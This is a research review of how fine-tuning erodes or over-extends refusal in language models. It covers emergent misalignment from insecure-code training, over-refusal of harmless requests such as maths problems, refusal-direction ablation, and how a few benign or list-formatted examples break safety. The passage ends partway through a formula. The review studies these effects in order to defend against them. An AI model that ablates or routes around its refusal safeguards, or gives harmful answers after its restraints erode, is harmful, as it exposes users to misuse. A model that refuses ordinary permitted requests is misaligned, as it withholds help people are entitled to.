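Mushtaq and colleagues call the spread they found "emergent misalignment", but they measured only refusals. The term originally described a model that, after narrow training on bad behaviour, does harmful things nobody requested. A recipe assistant would show emergent misalignment if it suggested a dangerous ingredient to a user who only wanted soup, whereas explaining how to poison a colleague's lunch when asked is over-broad compliance.

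In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 ordinary coding requests, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. They then asked the model eight open questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. A GPT-4o judge rated how well each answer fitted human values, from 0 to 100. According to the paper's supplement, the team counted ratings below 30 as misaligned and excluded incoherent answers. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and the original GPT-4o never did. With the more capable GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50%.

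The team compared this model with versions of GPT-4o fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests. The models trained on insecure code typically still refused explicit harmful requests. Those trained to comply carried them out, but didn't show the same broad misalignment on ordinary questions. Owain Evans, one of the researchers, also stressed in a talk, *Emergent Misalignment*, that the insecure-code model differs from a jailbroken one because it mostly refuses harmful requests.

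A safety test for one of these failures can therefore miss the other entirely. In *"Emergent misalignment" vs "Jailbroken models"*, yongzx notes that jailbreak studies use plainly harmful requests, while studies of emergent misalignment mostly use a small number of innocent ones (56 in the original work). Some newer tests cover both. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) scores eight behaviours separately, and for four of them, including dangerous content and abuse, it counts a refusal or another safe response as aligned. A model could look misaligned on those four just because it had stopped refusing. The scores for deception and sycophancy, also among the eight, don't have that problem.

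### Is it only lost refusal?

One of the referees for *Nature* doubted that the two effects were separate. According to the published *Peer Review File*, the referee cited earlier evidence that a single direction in a model's activations controls refusal, and so was not surprised that narrow data could remove refusal everywhere. Betley and colleagues replied that refusal protects against misuse by a user, whereas their model produced harmful content in response to harmless questions.

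The referee's explanation fits Mushtaq and colleagues' results much better than these. If the insecure code had worked by switching off refusal, the model should have complied with harmful requests, and it mostly didn't. *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned* makes a broader argument, that the fine-tuning broke the restraints developers had added to the base model, so the model fell back on its default behaviour. This is harder to rule out, because refusal is only one of those restraints. But it doesn't easily explain why the control models that Betley and colleagues trained on secure code didn't become misaligned, since their fine-tuning was similar.

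The compliance-trained models are an imperfect comparison because, as yongzx notes, only a few per cent of their training examples were harmful, whereas every example in the insecure-code dataset had a flaw. Betley and colleagues cite later work in which insecure code had to make up at least 75% of a mixture before emergent misalignment appeared. The comparison therefore can't rule out that models trained only on harmful compliance would also be misaligned on ordinary questions. It does show that a model can lose much of its refusal without becoming broadly misaligned.

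The two effects also respond differently to harmless training. Betley and colleagues report that further fine-tuning on a fairly small number of harmless examples notably reduced emergent misalignment, even when the examples came from a narrow task in another field. Harmless fine-tuning often weakens refusal, so a developer who used it to correct a misaligned model would need to check afterwards that the model still declined harmful requests.

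### A base model that answered everything with code

Betley and colleagues also ran their experiment on a base model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. After training on either the secure or the insecure code, it answered every question with code, including questions about boredom or ruling the world. Hewitt and colleagues' Python-trained models, by contrast, could answer many questions in prose.

This could be because there were 6,000 examples instead of 374, because the responses were pure code, or because the starting model specialised in programming. The behaviour resembles that of the chess-trained models, whose training data also lacked prose. So a more recent and much larger base model doesn't always become a general assistant after narrow training.

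Betley and colleagues rewrote each question as part of a small web program for the model to complete, so that they would get answers they could judge. In this format, the base models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers at a high rate, and those trained on secure code did not. This indicates that emergent misalignment doesn't require a model that has already learned to refuse. They advise caution about the exact rates, because a model that writes a line of malicious code may be giving a misaligned answer and also just repeating its training task.

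### When refusal spreads to harmless requests

Training a model to refuse can overshoot in the same way. For example, a harmful request in the training data might ask for help making a fake testimonial video. The harm lies in the deception, but the request also contains harmless phrases such as "Can you help me" and "create a video", and the refusal follows the whole request. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) calls such harmless parts refusal triggers.

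To test the idea, they had GPT-4o remove the harmful intent from the training requests and keep the rest. A request about breaking into a filing cabinet and stealing documents became one about opening a filing cabinet legally. They then trained a version of Llama-3-8B that somebody else had already fine-tuned not to refuse. The training minimised

$$L = \alpha L_{\text{refuse}} + (1 - \alpha) L_{\text{answer}}$$

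where $L_{\text{refuse}}$ is the loss on refusals of harmful requests, $L_{\text{answer}}$ is the loss on answers to harmless ones, and $\alpha$ sets the balance. Before training, the model refused 3.6% of the cleaned-up requests. With $\alpha = 1$, so that it saw only refusals, it refused all of them, which is unsurprising because nothing in the data rewarded an answer. With $\alpha = 0.2$ it still refused 71%. The rate fell to 45% when GPT-4o reworded the requests so loosely that they kept little of the original, such as a general question about obtaining documents from an office.

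The usual precaution is to mix general instructions with helpful answers into the training data. Xue and colleagues compared adding about 22,000 such examples from Alpaca with adding only 248 made from the cleaned-up requests. The first row below shows the share of harmful requests the model answered, and the other rows show the share of harmless requests it refused. Both measures rely on a search for refusal phrases.

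| Test | Before training | Refusals plus Alpaca | Refusals plus matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered (SORRY-Bench) | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |
| General requests refused (Koala) | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
| School maths problems refused (GSM8K) | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| Database tasks refused (SQL-1K) | 0.8% | 99.1% | 5.4% |
| Harmless lookalikes refused (OR-Bench, hard set) | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |

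The model refused 96% of school maths problems, which is far from what its trainers wanted. Refusal triggers explain only part of this, since few maths problems share wording with requests for help with crimes. A simpler explanation may be that the model learned to tell the two datasets apart by style, answering whatever looked like Alpaca and refusing the rest. Koala, which draws partly on Alpaca, had the lowest refusal rate of the harmless tests, which fits this explanation. But in a similar experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, the maths problems had a lower refusal rate than Koala. Matched examples would remove the shortcut, because they differ from the requests the model should refuse only in being harmless.

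Even with the matched examples, the model refused more harmless requests on every test than it had before training, and it answered more harmful ones than the model trained with Alpaca. When Xue and colleagues used looser rewordings as the harmless examples, harmful compliance on SORRY-Bench fell from 8% to about 4%, but refusals on Koala rose from 21% to 55–60%.

The training method also made a large difference. With reinforcement learning instead of supervised training, and Alpaca again as the harmless data, the same model refused no maths problems and only 2.1% of database tasks. Refusal still spread to harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, and the model refused 98.5% of them.

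The wording of the refusals also matters. *Refuse without Refusal* kept the same 256 harmful training requests and added a stock refusal sentence to about 51 of the responses, chosen because they contained a particular keyword. It then tested the models on harmless requests with the same keywords and found that both the regularity of the sentence and its link to a keyword affected how often the models wrongly refused.

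Refusal also spreads from one kind of harm to others, which developers may welcome. *C-ΔΘ* (2026) edited a small part of the weights in Llama and Gemma models to strengthen refusal in one category, such as crime or hate. Refusal increased in neighbouring categories too, most strongly in the larger and better-aligned models.

### Refusing requests that make no sense

Some requests deserve a refusal because they rest on a mistake. Tylenol is a brand of acetaminophen, so a user who asks why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol is asking for false information, probably without knowing it. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *When helpfulness backfires*, gave five models 50 requests that treated two names for one drug as different medicines. GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini complied with all 50 and Llama-3-8B with 47, although earlier tests had shown the models could match the names almost perfectly.

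The team then fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3-8B on 300 such requests about general drugs, each paired with a clear rejection. It tested both models on cancer drugs absent from the training data and on three subjects outside medicine: performers, writers and their pen names, and places. One request about places warned of a disaster in the Big Apple and asked for a note sending people to New York City instead.

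On cancer drugs, GPT-4o-mini went from rejecting 12 of 100 requests to rejecting all 100, and in 79 of them it correctly explained that the two names meant the same drug. Llama-3-8B went from 30 to 99, with the correct explanation in 70. Chen and colleagues report similar gains in the other subjects. The models needed to know the facts to do this, but they didn't need to learn them from the 300 examples. Even without fine-tuning, GPT-4 and GPT-4o rejected 94% of the original requests when the prompt allowed refusal and included a reminder to recall the facts about the drugs.

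The fine-tuned models also received 20 logical requests. GPT-4o-mini complied with 15 and Llama-3-8B with 12. Chen and colleagues don't consider this over-refusal, because the models always explained that the request might be unrealistic. That seems too lenient, because the original GPT-4o-mini had complied with all five requests that the fine-tuned version refused. All five were for notes about cancelled concerts, including one saying that Katy Perry would replace Lady Gaga.

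Refusal seems to have depended more on the form of the request than on its subject. Both fine-tuned models wrote all the notes about real drug recalls, even though their training had been about drugs. Most of the concert requests asked to replace one performer with another, much as the training requests asked to replace one drug with another.

None of this shows that the models became better at refusing harmful requests. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) gives some reason to expect little carry-over. It trained probes on models' activations to separate requests they refused from requests they answered. Probes trained on harmful requests were 80% to 86% accurate on questions that models decline for lack of knowledge, but probes trained on those questions were only 58% to 63% accurate on harmful requests. Illogical drug requests are closer to the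 knowledge questions, because their flaw is factual. However, the probes only detect the boundary a model already has between refusing and answering, and training may move that boundary in ways the probe results don't predict.

### How far each one spreads

These experiments used different models and tests, so only a rough comparison is possible. One way to make it is to divide the change outside the trained area by the change inside it:

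$$\text{spread} = \frac{\text{change in refusal rate elsewhere}}{\text{change in refusal rate in the trained area}}$$

A value of 0 means that refusals changed only in the area the developers intended, and 1 means that they changed just as much elsewhere. The changes below are in percentage points, calculated from the published rates.

| Training | In the trained area | Elsewhere | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
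| Mistral, fewer cybersecurity refusals | −61 | Bias, −2 | 0.03 |
| Mistral, fewer cybersecurity refusals | −61 | General safety, −30 | 0.49 |
| Mistral, fewer safety refusals | −57 | Bias, −57 | 0.99 |
| Qwen, fewer safety refusals | −80 | Cybersecurity, −80 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3, more refusals, with Alpaca | +84 | Maths, +96 | 1.14 |
| Llama-3, more refusals, with matched examples | +78 | Maths, +1 | 0.01 |
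| GPT-4o-mini, rejecting illogical drug requests | +88 | Logical requests, +25 | 0.28 |

Compliance and refusal can each stay almost entirely within the trained area or spread completely to others. The two Llama-3 rows are the most informative, because their harmful training requests were the same and only the harmless examples differed. Those examples showed the model where refusal should stop. Mushtaq and colleagues' extra refusals similarly showed the model where compliance should stop, but less effectively.

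The spread of refusal is much easier to notice than its loss. If a maths tutor declines nearly every problem, its users will complain on the first day. But patients who ask a hospital's chatbot about their medication have no reason to check whether it has stopped refusing requests about weapons.

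## What changes inside the model when refusal fails

If the recipe assistant used to refuse requests for help with poisoning but answers them after fine-tuning, there are two possible explanations. The model may no longer distinguish these requests from harmless ones, or it may still distinguish them without refusing. Most of the evidence favours the second explanation, though the methods are less conclusive than some of the papers suggest. All the evidence comes from models with published weights, because researchers need access to a model's internals to study this.

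### Telling harmful requests from harmless ones

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataShield*, examined Llama-3-8B-Instruct before and after harmless fine-tuning. They computed two directions in the model's activations, one separating harmful prompts from harmless ones and the other separating compliant answers from refusals. In the middle layers the two directions were nearly at right angles, so activations can move along one with little movement along the other.

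After fine-tuning, the activations for harmful requests had moved far towards compliance and slightly towards the harmless side of the first direction. Harmful and harmless requests still formed clearly separate groups, so Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model could still tell them apart and had simply become more compliant. They concede that the slight shift alone can't show whether the model now treats harmful requests as harmless.

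In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a more extreme case by fine-tuning three coding models on 300 harmful requests with compliant answers. They then trained probes, the small classifiers described earlier, on the activations at the end of each prompt to separate 300 harmful cybersecurity requests from 300 harmless ones.

They report the result as an AUC, the area under a curve that plots correct detections against false alarms. It equals the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen harmful request higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing would give 0.5. If two harmful requests score 0.9 and 0.4 and two harmless ones score 0.5 and 0.1, the harmful request scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75.

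In the late layers, the AUC stayed above 0.97 for all three models, and the results were almost the same before and after training. Yet in a separate test, the fine-tuned models complied with 97% to 98% of the harmful requests.

A high AUC shows that the activations contain enough information to separate the two groups, but not that the model uses it. The probe might rely on topic or vocabulary, for example if harmful requests mention malware more often. Tian and colleagues also trained a new probe for each version of the model, so the information could have moved to a different part of the activations without lowering the score. They acknowledge that their probes don't show that the original safety mechanism is intact. A stricter test would train a probe on the original model, apply it unchanged to the fine-tuned one, and use pairs of requests that differ by only a word or two.

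### How sensitive refusal is to small changes in the weights

If the model can still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, refusal must fail between that distinction and the answer. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues place the failure close to the output. They argue that a model learns during pretraining to represent harmful content, and that alignment then teaches it to route those representations to a refusal.

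They started with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and trained safer versions of each on 256 or about 10,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. They then trained all the weights on 100 examples from Alpaca for five passes. GPT-4o mini judged the responses to HEx-PHI, a set of harmful requests. The table gives the harmful-compliance rate and the score on MMLU, the multiple-choice knowledge test, before and after the Alpaca training.

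| Starting model | Llama, harmful rate | Llama, MMLU | Qwen, harmful rate | Qwen, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original instruct model | 6.2% → 75.4% | 68.6 → 55.0 | 7.3% → 63.6% | 74.3 → 69.7 |
| With 256 refusals | 0% → 85.7% | 66.5 → 52.5 | 0% → 72.4% | 74.0 → 70.9 |
| With 10,000 refusals | 0% → 59.6% | 63.1 → 47.2 | 0% → 67.5% | 73.7 → 68.7 |

This training damaged more than refusal in Llama, which lost 14 to 16 points on a test of general ability where guessing scores 25. Guo and colleagues describe the loss of general ability as mild, which is fair for Qwen but not for Llama. A Llama version aligned by preference training went from 0% to 67% after the same 100 examples, so the collapse of refusal isn't limited to models that learned it by supervised training.

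To find out where the weights matter most, the team used Fisher information, which measures how much a model's output probabilities change when its weights change slightly. Some combinations of weights matter far more than others. If the weights move a small distance $d$ along one direction, the change in the outputs is roughly

$$\text{change} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lambda\, d^2$$

Here $\lambda$ is the sensitivity in that direction. With $\lambda = 2$ and $d = 0.1$, the change is 0.01. If $\lambda$ becomes 11.2 times larger, the same movement produces a change of 0.112.

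Guo and colleagues estimated $\lambda$ separately for each block of weights, first using refusals of 100 harmful prompts and then, for comparison, correct answers to 100 science questions. Sensitivity was more concentrated for refusal, where the strongest directions accounted for 49% of the measured total, against 27% for science. Safety training had lowered the largest $\lambda$ by a factor of about 100 in most layers. After the 100 Alpaca examples, it fell further in the middle layers but rose 11.2-fold in one weight matrix of the last layer. For the science questions, it rose only 1.2-fold in that matrix.

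The team concludes that refusal depends on a narrow path near the output, and that fine-tuning makes this path fragile. But the rise in sensitivity could also be a consequence of weaker refusal. The estimate uses the gradient for a fixed refusal text, which grows whenever the model becomes less likely to produce that text. In the simplest case, where $p$ is the probability of the refusal's first word, the squared gradient for that word's score is $(1-p)^2$. If $p$ falls from 0.97 to 0.90, the squared gradient rises about 11-fold, from 0.0009 to 0.01. This effect doesn't explain why sensitivity kept falling in the middle layers, so it can't be the full explanation, but it makes the 11.2-fold figure weak evidence about causes.

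### The contest over the first word

The next experiment looks at what the model computes as it begins its answer. Before a language model turns its preferences into probabilities, it gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. The team applied the model's final scoring step to the activations of earlier layers too, which shows roughly what the model would write if it stopped there. They made one list of words that typically open refusals and another of words that open compliant answers, and calculated for each layer

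$$\text{margin} = \text{highest refusal-word score} - \text{highest compliance-word score}$$

A positive margin favours refusal. These invented numbers for the poisoning request follow the pattern that Guo and colleagues describe:

| Model | Layer | Refusal word | Compliance word | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | Middle | 3 | 4 | −1 |
| Aligned | Last | 14 | 9 | +5 |
| Fine-tuned | Middle | 3 | 6 | −3 |
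| Fine-tuned | Last | 12 | 15 | −3 |

If these were the only two words available, the aligned model would open with the refusal word 99% of the time and the fine-tuned model 5% of the time. The fine-tuned model's refusal score still rises steeply towards the end, from 3 to 12, but it ends up lower than the compliance score because the compliance score rises earlier and further.

These scores only describe the model, so the team also intervened with activation patching. They ran the same harmful prompt through the aligned and the fine-tuned model, copied one layer's activations from the first into the second at the point where the response begins, and let the second model finish its computation. The effect of the patch is

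$$\text{effect} = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{fine-tuned}}}{m_{\text{aligned}} - m_{\text{fine-tuned}}}$$

where each $m$ is a final margin. With the invented margins of +5 and −3, a patch that raised the fine-tuned model's margin to +4 would have an effect of 7/8, or 87.5%. In the real experiment, patches had more effect in later layers, and one at the last layer restored 96.9% of the margin. Copying the last layer in the opposite direction turned the aligned model's margin negative.

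The experiment's design almost guarantees a figure like 96.9%, so the result doesn't prove that the fault lies in the last layer. The model calculates its scores for the first word directly from the last layer's activations at that position, so replacing them replaces nearly everything that determines the result. The weaker effect of earlier patches is more informative. When the fine-tuned model received the aligned model's activations partway through, its remaining layers still pushed it towards compliance. That fits a fault in the later layers, although those layers also read activations from the rest of the prompt, which the patch left unchanged.

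### Why a few examples bring refusal back

Refusal was as easy to restore as to remove. After fine-tuning on 100 examples, training on only 10 safety examples brought the rate of harmful responses back to 0%. After fine-tuning on 5,000 examples, 50 safety examples were enough. Without retraining, starting the response with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" lowered the rate from 85.7% to 34.9% in the Llama version with 256 refusals, and from 59.6% to 2.1% in the version with 10,000.

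Guo and colleagues argue that ten examples are too few to teach a model what is harmful, and that a stock apology teaches it nothing. The model must therefore have kept its knowledge of what is harmful and needed only a little training to act on it.

The argument is plausible, but a model could also reach a harmful rate of 0% by refusing too much, including ordinary requests. The team gave the repaired models knowledge tests, and most scores held steady. But such tests usually compare the probabilities of fixed answers, so they wouldn't show whether a model had started to refuse ordinary requests.

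Opening with a refusal also doesn't guarantee that the model will keep refusing. Tian and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct on harmful coding examples and gave it 110 harmful requests. For 32 of them, the model put more than 90% probability on opening with a refusal, yet it produced harmful content for 22 of those. This model had learned from harmful answers, so the figure probably overstates the problem for a recipe assistant. Still, a margin calculated at the first word can leave out much of what happens afterwards.

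### The weights that produce harmful answers

A model that stops refusing must also be able to write the harmful answer. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, looked for the weights responsible. They collected harmful answers from models whose refusal they had disabled, and gave each weight $W$ a score

$$I = W \times \frac{\partial L}{\partial W}$$

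where $L$ is the loss on the harmful answers. The score estimates what happens when the weight is set to zero. For example, a weight of 0.5 with a gradient of −0.2 has a score of −0.1, so removing it would raise the loss by about 0.1 and make the harmful answer less likely. The team removed the weights with the most negative scores, except those that also mattered for ordinary instructions.

Removing about 0.0005% to 0.001% of all weights, or 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion, made harmful answers much rarer even under strong jailbreaks and mostly preserved general abilities. When refusal was also disabled, the models often responded to harmful requests with incoherent text. Removing weights chosen using one kind of harm, such as malware, also reduced other kinds, such as hate speech. The models could still identify harmful requests and explain the danger when the first words of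 the reply were supplied. Refusing harmful requests, recognizing them and writing harmful answers therefore seem to depend on largely separate weights, so fine-tuning could damage one of these abilities without the others.

To test the effect of harmless fine-tuning, the team trained both the original and the pruned models on Dolly for one pass with LoRA. The table shows their average StrongREJECT scores, which run from 0 to 1. The scores before training come from a separate part of the study, in which the team gave the models the same kind of HEx-PHI requests in plain English.

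| Model | Original, before → after Dolly | Pruned, before → after Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.026 → 0.300 | 0.004 → 0.036 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 0.088 → 0.204 | 0.011 → 0.083 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 0.095 → 0.224 | 0.013 → 0.153 |

For Llama, removing the weights beforehand prevented most of the damage. This suggests that harmless fine-tuning had mainly released an ability the model already had. The results for the largest model, Qwen 32B, support this much less. Its pruned version ended with a lower score than the original, but the score rose by 0.140, about as much as the original's 0.129. The pruned models also refused more requests in general, including harmless ones, so they may have done better partly because they had more refusal to lose.

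Orgad and colleagues say the weights they found are necessary for harmful answers but are not the complete mechanism, because a model with only those weights would produce nothing usable. Pruning also does not erase the underlying knowledge. Fine-tuning on 30 harmful examples restored most of the ability to give harmful answers, although some of the new answers copied the form of harmful advice without its substance.

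### Do some harmless examples conflict with safety?

He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, offer a rival explanation that starts from the training data. A harmless example can push the weights in nearly the same direction as a harmful one would. If $g(z)$ is the gradient for a training example $z$, one small training step on $z$ lowers the loss on another example $z'$ by approximately

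$$\eta\; g(z) \cdot g(z')$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. When $z'$ is a harmful request with a compliant answer and the product is positive, training on $z$ makes that answer more likely.

The team ranked harmless examples by how closely their gradients matched those of 10 harmful answers, minus how closely they matched those of safe answers to the same requests. They then trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 Alpaca examples at a time. Before this training, the judge rated none of the model's answers fully harmful.

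| The 100 examples | Harmful rate after training |
|---|---|
| Random | 13.0% |
| Ranked highest | 66.5% |
| Ranked lowest | 3.8% |
| Ranked highest, without the safe answers | 46.6% |
| Ranked lowest, without the safe answers | 53.1% |

The first three rows match what the conflict explanation predicts, and the highest-ranked harmless examples did as much damage as 100 openly harmful ones (65.8%). The last two rows go against it, because when the ranking ignored the safe answers, the examples expected to be safest did at least as much damage as those expected to be worst.

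Guo and colleagues tested whether conflict is necessary. If it were, examples with little conflict should leave refusal intact. They compared random sets of 100 Alpaca examples with low-conflict sets, which they chose either by a ranking based on the work of He and colleagues or by a later method from Guan and colleagues. These are the harmful rates for Llama-3.1:

| Starting model | Random | Low conflict, first ranking | Low conflict, second ranking |
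|---|---|---|---|
| Original instruct model | 76.2% | 52.7% | 66.7% |
| With 256 refusals | 83.0% | 54.2% | 61.8% |
| With 10,000 refusals | 63.4% | 54.6% | 70.6% |

Low-conflict examples usually did less damage, but they still did a lot, and in one case they did more than random examples. Guo and colleagues conclude that conflict affects how much refusal a model loses, but that a model can lose refusal without it.

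The first ranking is a poor test of that claim because it measured only similarity to harmful answers. That version had already failed in the earlier study, where the examples it ranked safest produced a harmful rate of 53.1%, almost the same as here. The second ranking doesn't have this problem. The random sets show that breaking refusal doesn't require choosing unusual examples, but random examples may contain conflict too.

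Better evidence that conflict is not the only cause comes from He and colleagues themselves. The gradients of random Alpaca examples pointed, on average, slightly away from those of harmful answers, with a cosine similarity of about −0.04, yet training on the Alpaca examples still produced a harmful rate of 13%.

The style of the answers also mattered. Rewriting the responses in a random set as lists raised the harmful rate from 13.0% to 55.5%. Lists and maths problems were also common among the most damaging examples. He and colleagues suggest that such data may change the first words of a response from an apology to something like "1." That would fit the competition between opening words, and it would put a recipe assistant at risk, since its training data consist almost entirely of lists. Zhang and colleagues, using a different ranking, found instead that open-ended questions with long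 answers did the most damage, so format alone does not reliably predict which data are harmful.

### A single direction for refusal

Another explanation concerns the activations themselves. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. For each one, they subtracted the average activations for harmless instructions from those for harmful ones and selected the most effective of the resulting directions, $\hat{r}$. They could remove it from any activations $x$ by calculating

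$$x' = x - \hat{r}\,(\hat{r} \cdot x)$$

Removing this direction largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests. Adding it to the activations for harmless requests made the models refuse those too. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that it could be dangerous.

The team could also remove the direction permanently by editing the weights, without any harmful training examples. On the HarmBench test, the edited Qwen 7B complied with 79% of harmful requests. The edited Llama-2 7B complied with 80% when it had no system prompt but only 23% with its default one, so refusal in that model didn't depend only on the direction.

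These interventions show how little it takes to disable refusal, but Arditi and colleagues applied them to released chat models. In *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, Du, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested whether harmless fine-tuning disturbs the same direction. They trained three models, from the Llama-2, Llama-3 and Qwen2 families, on a mixture of reasoning problems and general conversation, and recalculated the direction as training went on. It drifted from its original position in all three, most sharply in the first pass through the data and strongly in the layers near the output.

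They then added a penalty for moving the activations along the original direction. A moderate penalty reduced both the drift and the loss of safety, which is good evidence that the two are connected. The experiment doesn't completely isolate the drift's effect, because the penalty applied to every layer and every response token and may have restrained other changes too.

This drift could explain why refusal fails while probes still score well. Suppose fine-tuning rotates the direction that separates harmful requests from harmless ones, but the later layers still respond to the old direction. A newly trained probe would learn the rotated direction and achieve a high AUC, even though the signal no longer reached the part of the model that produces refusals. Du and colleagues did not test this possibility.

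A difference between harmful and harmless prompts may also mix harmfulness with refusal. According to the summary of later research in *Minionese* (2026), Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness is represented at the end of the instruction, and refusal at the formatting tokens that follow it. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can control refusal, not just one direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* compared 11 directions and found that those for safety refusals were more similar to one another than to those for requests the model couldn't fulfil.

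### Spillover as a general feature of fine-tuning

Refusal may be one of many behaviours that change when a model learns something else. Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues study this mathematically in *Local Edits, Global Spillover*. For example, a simple model might multiply each number in its input by a weight and add up the results. Training it to raise its output by 1 for the input (1, 0) increases the first weight by 1. Its output for (0.6, 0.8) then rises by 0.6, although that input was never in the training data. Its output for (0, 1) doesn't change, because the first weight is multiplied by 0.

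Their theorem extends the idea to more complicated models trained on a few examples. Leaving out several conditions and constants, it states that

$$\text{spillover} \ge c\,\gamma^2 \times (\text{average squared change on the training examples})$$

Spillover is the average squared change in the outputs for other inputs, and $c$ is a constant. The overlap $\gamma$ measures how strongly the weight changes that training can produce also affect these outputs. If $\gamma$ is well above zero, a model can't learn the new task without changing them too.

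Awasthi and colleagues tested the theory on artificial data with linear models and small neural networks, including one with a single attention layer. Spillover rose with the overlap. Penalising changes to the weights kept them closer to their starting values, but spillover remained large when the overlap was large. The researchers say more detailed study is needed to confirm the explanation for large language models. The theorem assumes a squared-error loss, which isn't the usual loss for language models, and its guarantee weakens as the training set grows. It also counts any change in output as spillover, so it can't predict whether a model will refuse less or more.

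In a related theory, *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) derives a minimum loss of alignment that grows, early in training, with the fourth power of training time. Doubling the training time would multiply this minimum by 16, so a smooth process could look like a sudden collapse. The harmful rates in *When Safety Routing Breaks* can't test this, because most of the damage had happened by the first measurement. In the version aligned by preference training, the rate was 67.0% after 100 examples and 67.9% after 5,000.

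Guo and colleagues did test whether limiting the changes to the weights protects refusal. They compared ordinary training with LoRA and with adaptive sharpness-aware minimisation (ASAM), which looks for weights where small shifts barely affect the training loss. These are the harmful rates for the versions that had trained on 10,000 refusals:

| Method | Llama, 100 examples | Llama, 5,000 | Qwen, 100 examples | Qwen, 5,000 |
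|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 59.6% | 67.6% | 67.5% | 57.6% |
| LoRA | 11.0% | 31.2% | 2.5% | 16.7% |
| ASAM | 42.1% | 49.4% | 24.5% | 34.2% |

Both methods helped, but they helped less with more data. In the Llama version with only 256 refusals, LoRA's harmful rate rose from 24.5% after 100 examples to 58.8% after 5,000. Guo and colleagues take this as support for their account that both methods reduce sensitivity near the output until the accumulated changes become too large.

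However, LoRA did much better than ASAM in every comparison in the table, even though ASAM is the method designed to reduce sharpness. This suggests that sensitivity was not the main cause. LoRA may have protected refusal by changing the model less overall. After 100 examples, the Llama model in the table scored 65.3 on MMLU with LoRA and 47.2 with ordinary training, so LoRA preserved general knowledge as well as refusals. The methods also used different batch sizes, and LoRA used a different learning rate, so it is harder to attribute the result to any one mechanism.

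## Methods for keeping refusal during fine-tuning

The recipe data contain no refusals, so the most direct method is to add some. Other methods keep the same data but change training or inference.

### Adding refusals to the training data

In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) mixed between 100 and 2,000 safety examples into 20,000 general instructions from Alpaca. Each example paired a harmful request with a safe response written by GPT-3.5, usually a refusal. They trained LLaMA-7B, LLaMA-13B and Falcon-7B with LoRA. They found that adding about 3% safety examples, or a few hundred, made the models substantially safer, and that 500 to 1,000 were enough for a large improvement. General ability hardly changed. LLaMA-7B scored 77.2% on a reading test without the safety examples and 77.1% with all 2,000.

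With 2,000 examples, however, the model responded with exaggerated caution to more than half of 50 harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones, such as a question about where to shoot a photo. Models trained to refuse harmful questions, such as how to break into a house, complied with harmful instructions, such as a command to write a guide to burglary, more often than models trained to refuse instructions.

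Bianchi and colleagues started from base models, so they showed that a few safety examples can teach refusal alongside general instructions. *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* (Kim, Kwak and colleagues, 2025) used the same safety data on Llama-2-7B-Chat, a model that already refused. Mixing the safety examples into the Dolly training data lowered the harmful-compliance rate from 16.0% to 4.8%, and mixing them into Alpaca lowered it from 18.5% to 9.8%. The quality of ordinary answers barely changed.

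They also tried a stricter use of the examples, called A-GEM. It compares the gradient $g$ from the new task with the average gradient $s$ from the safety examples. If the two point more than 90 degrees apart, a step on the new task would make the safe responses less likely, so A-GEM removes the conflicting part:

$$g' = g - \frac{g \cdot s}{\lVert s \rVert^2}\, s$$

This cut the harmful rate to 0.6% after fine-tuning on Dolly and 2.3% after Alpaca, but it reduced quality more. On a scale from 1 to 10, the Dolly model's score dropped from 4.46 to 3.81 and the Alpaca model's from 4.98 to 4.16.

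How well safety examples work also depends on the training settings. *AsFT* (2025), which proposes a competing method, reports that they worked well only within a narrow range of learning rates, and that harmful scores rose quickly outside that range.

A bigger weakness is that safety examples may not cover every kind of harmful request. In *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) added safety examples to a training set of school maths problems. When the examples resembled the test requests in style, harmful compliance fell almost to zero. The team then wrote 100 requests that combined a maths problem with a harmful demand. The original model had resisted nearly all of them, but the maths-trained model complied with many, even with the safety examples in its training data. Similarly, a few hundred refusals about burglary and fraud may not teach the recipe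 assistant to refuse a request for a cake that hides the taste of rat poison. Mushtaq and colleagues' extra refusals had a similar limit, restoring refusal in some areas but not others.

*Beyond Average Safety* (2026) points out that when training targets average behaviour on a safety dataset, a model can meet the target and still get much worse on a small but important group of requests.

### Protecting the directions linked to refusal

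*RefusalGuard* changes the training procedure. It keeps the aligned model's weights fixed and trains small modules that edit the model's activations as it processes text. Before training, it extracts from the original model a few directions in the activations that are linked to refusal. It then minimises

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \times \text{average of } \lVert P\delta \rVert^2$$
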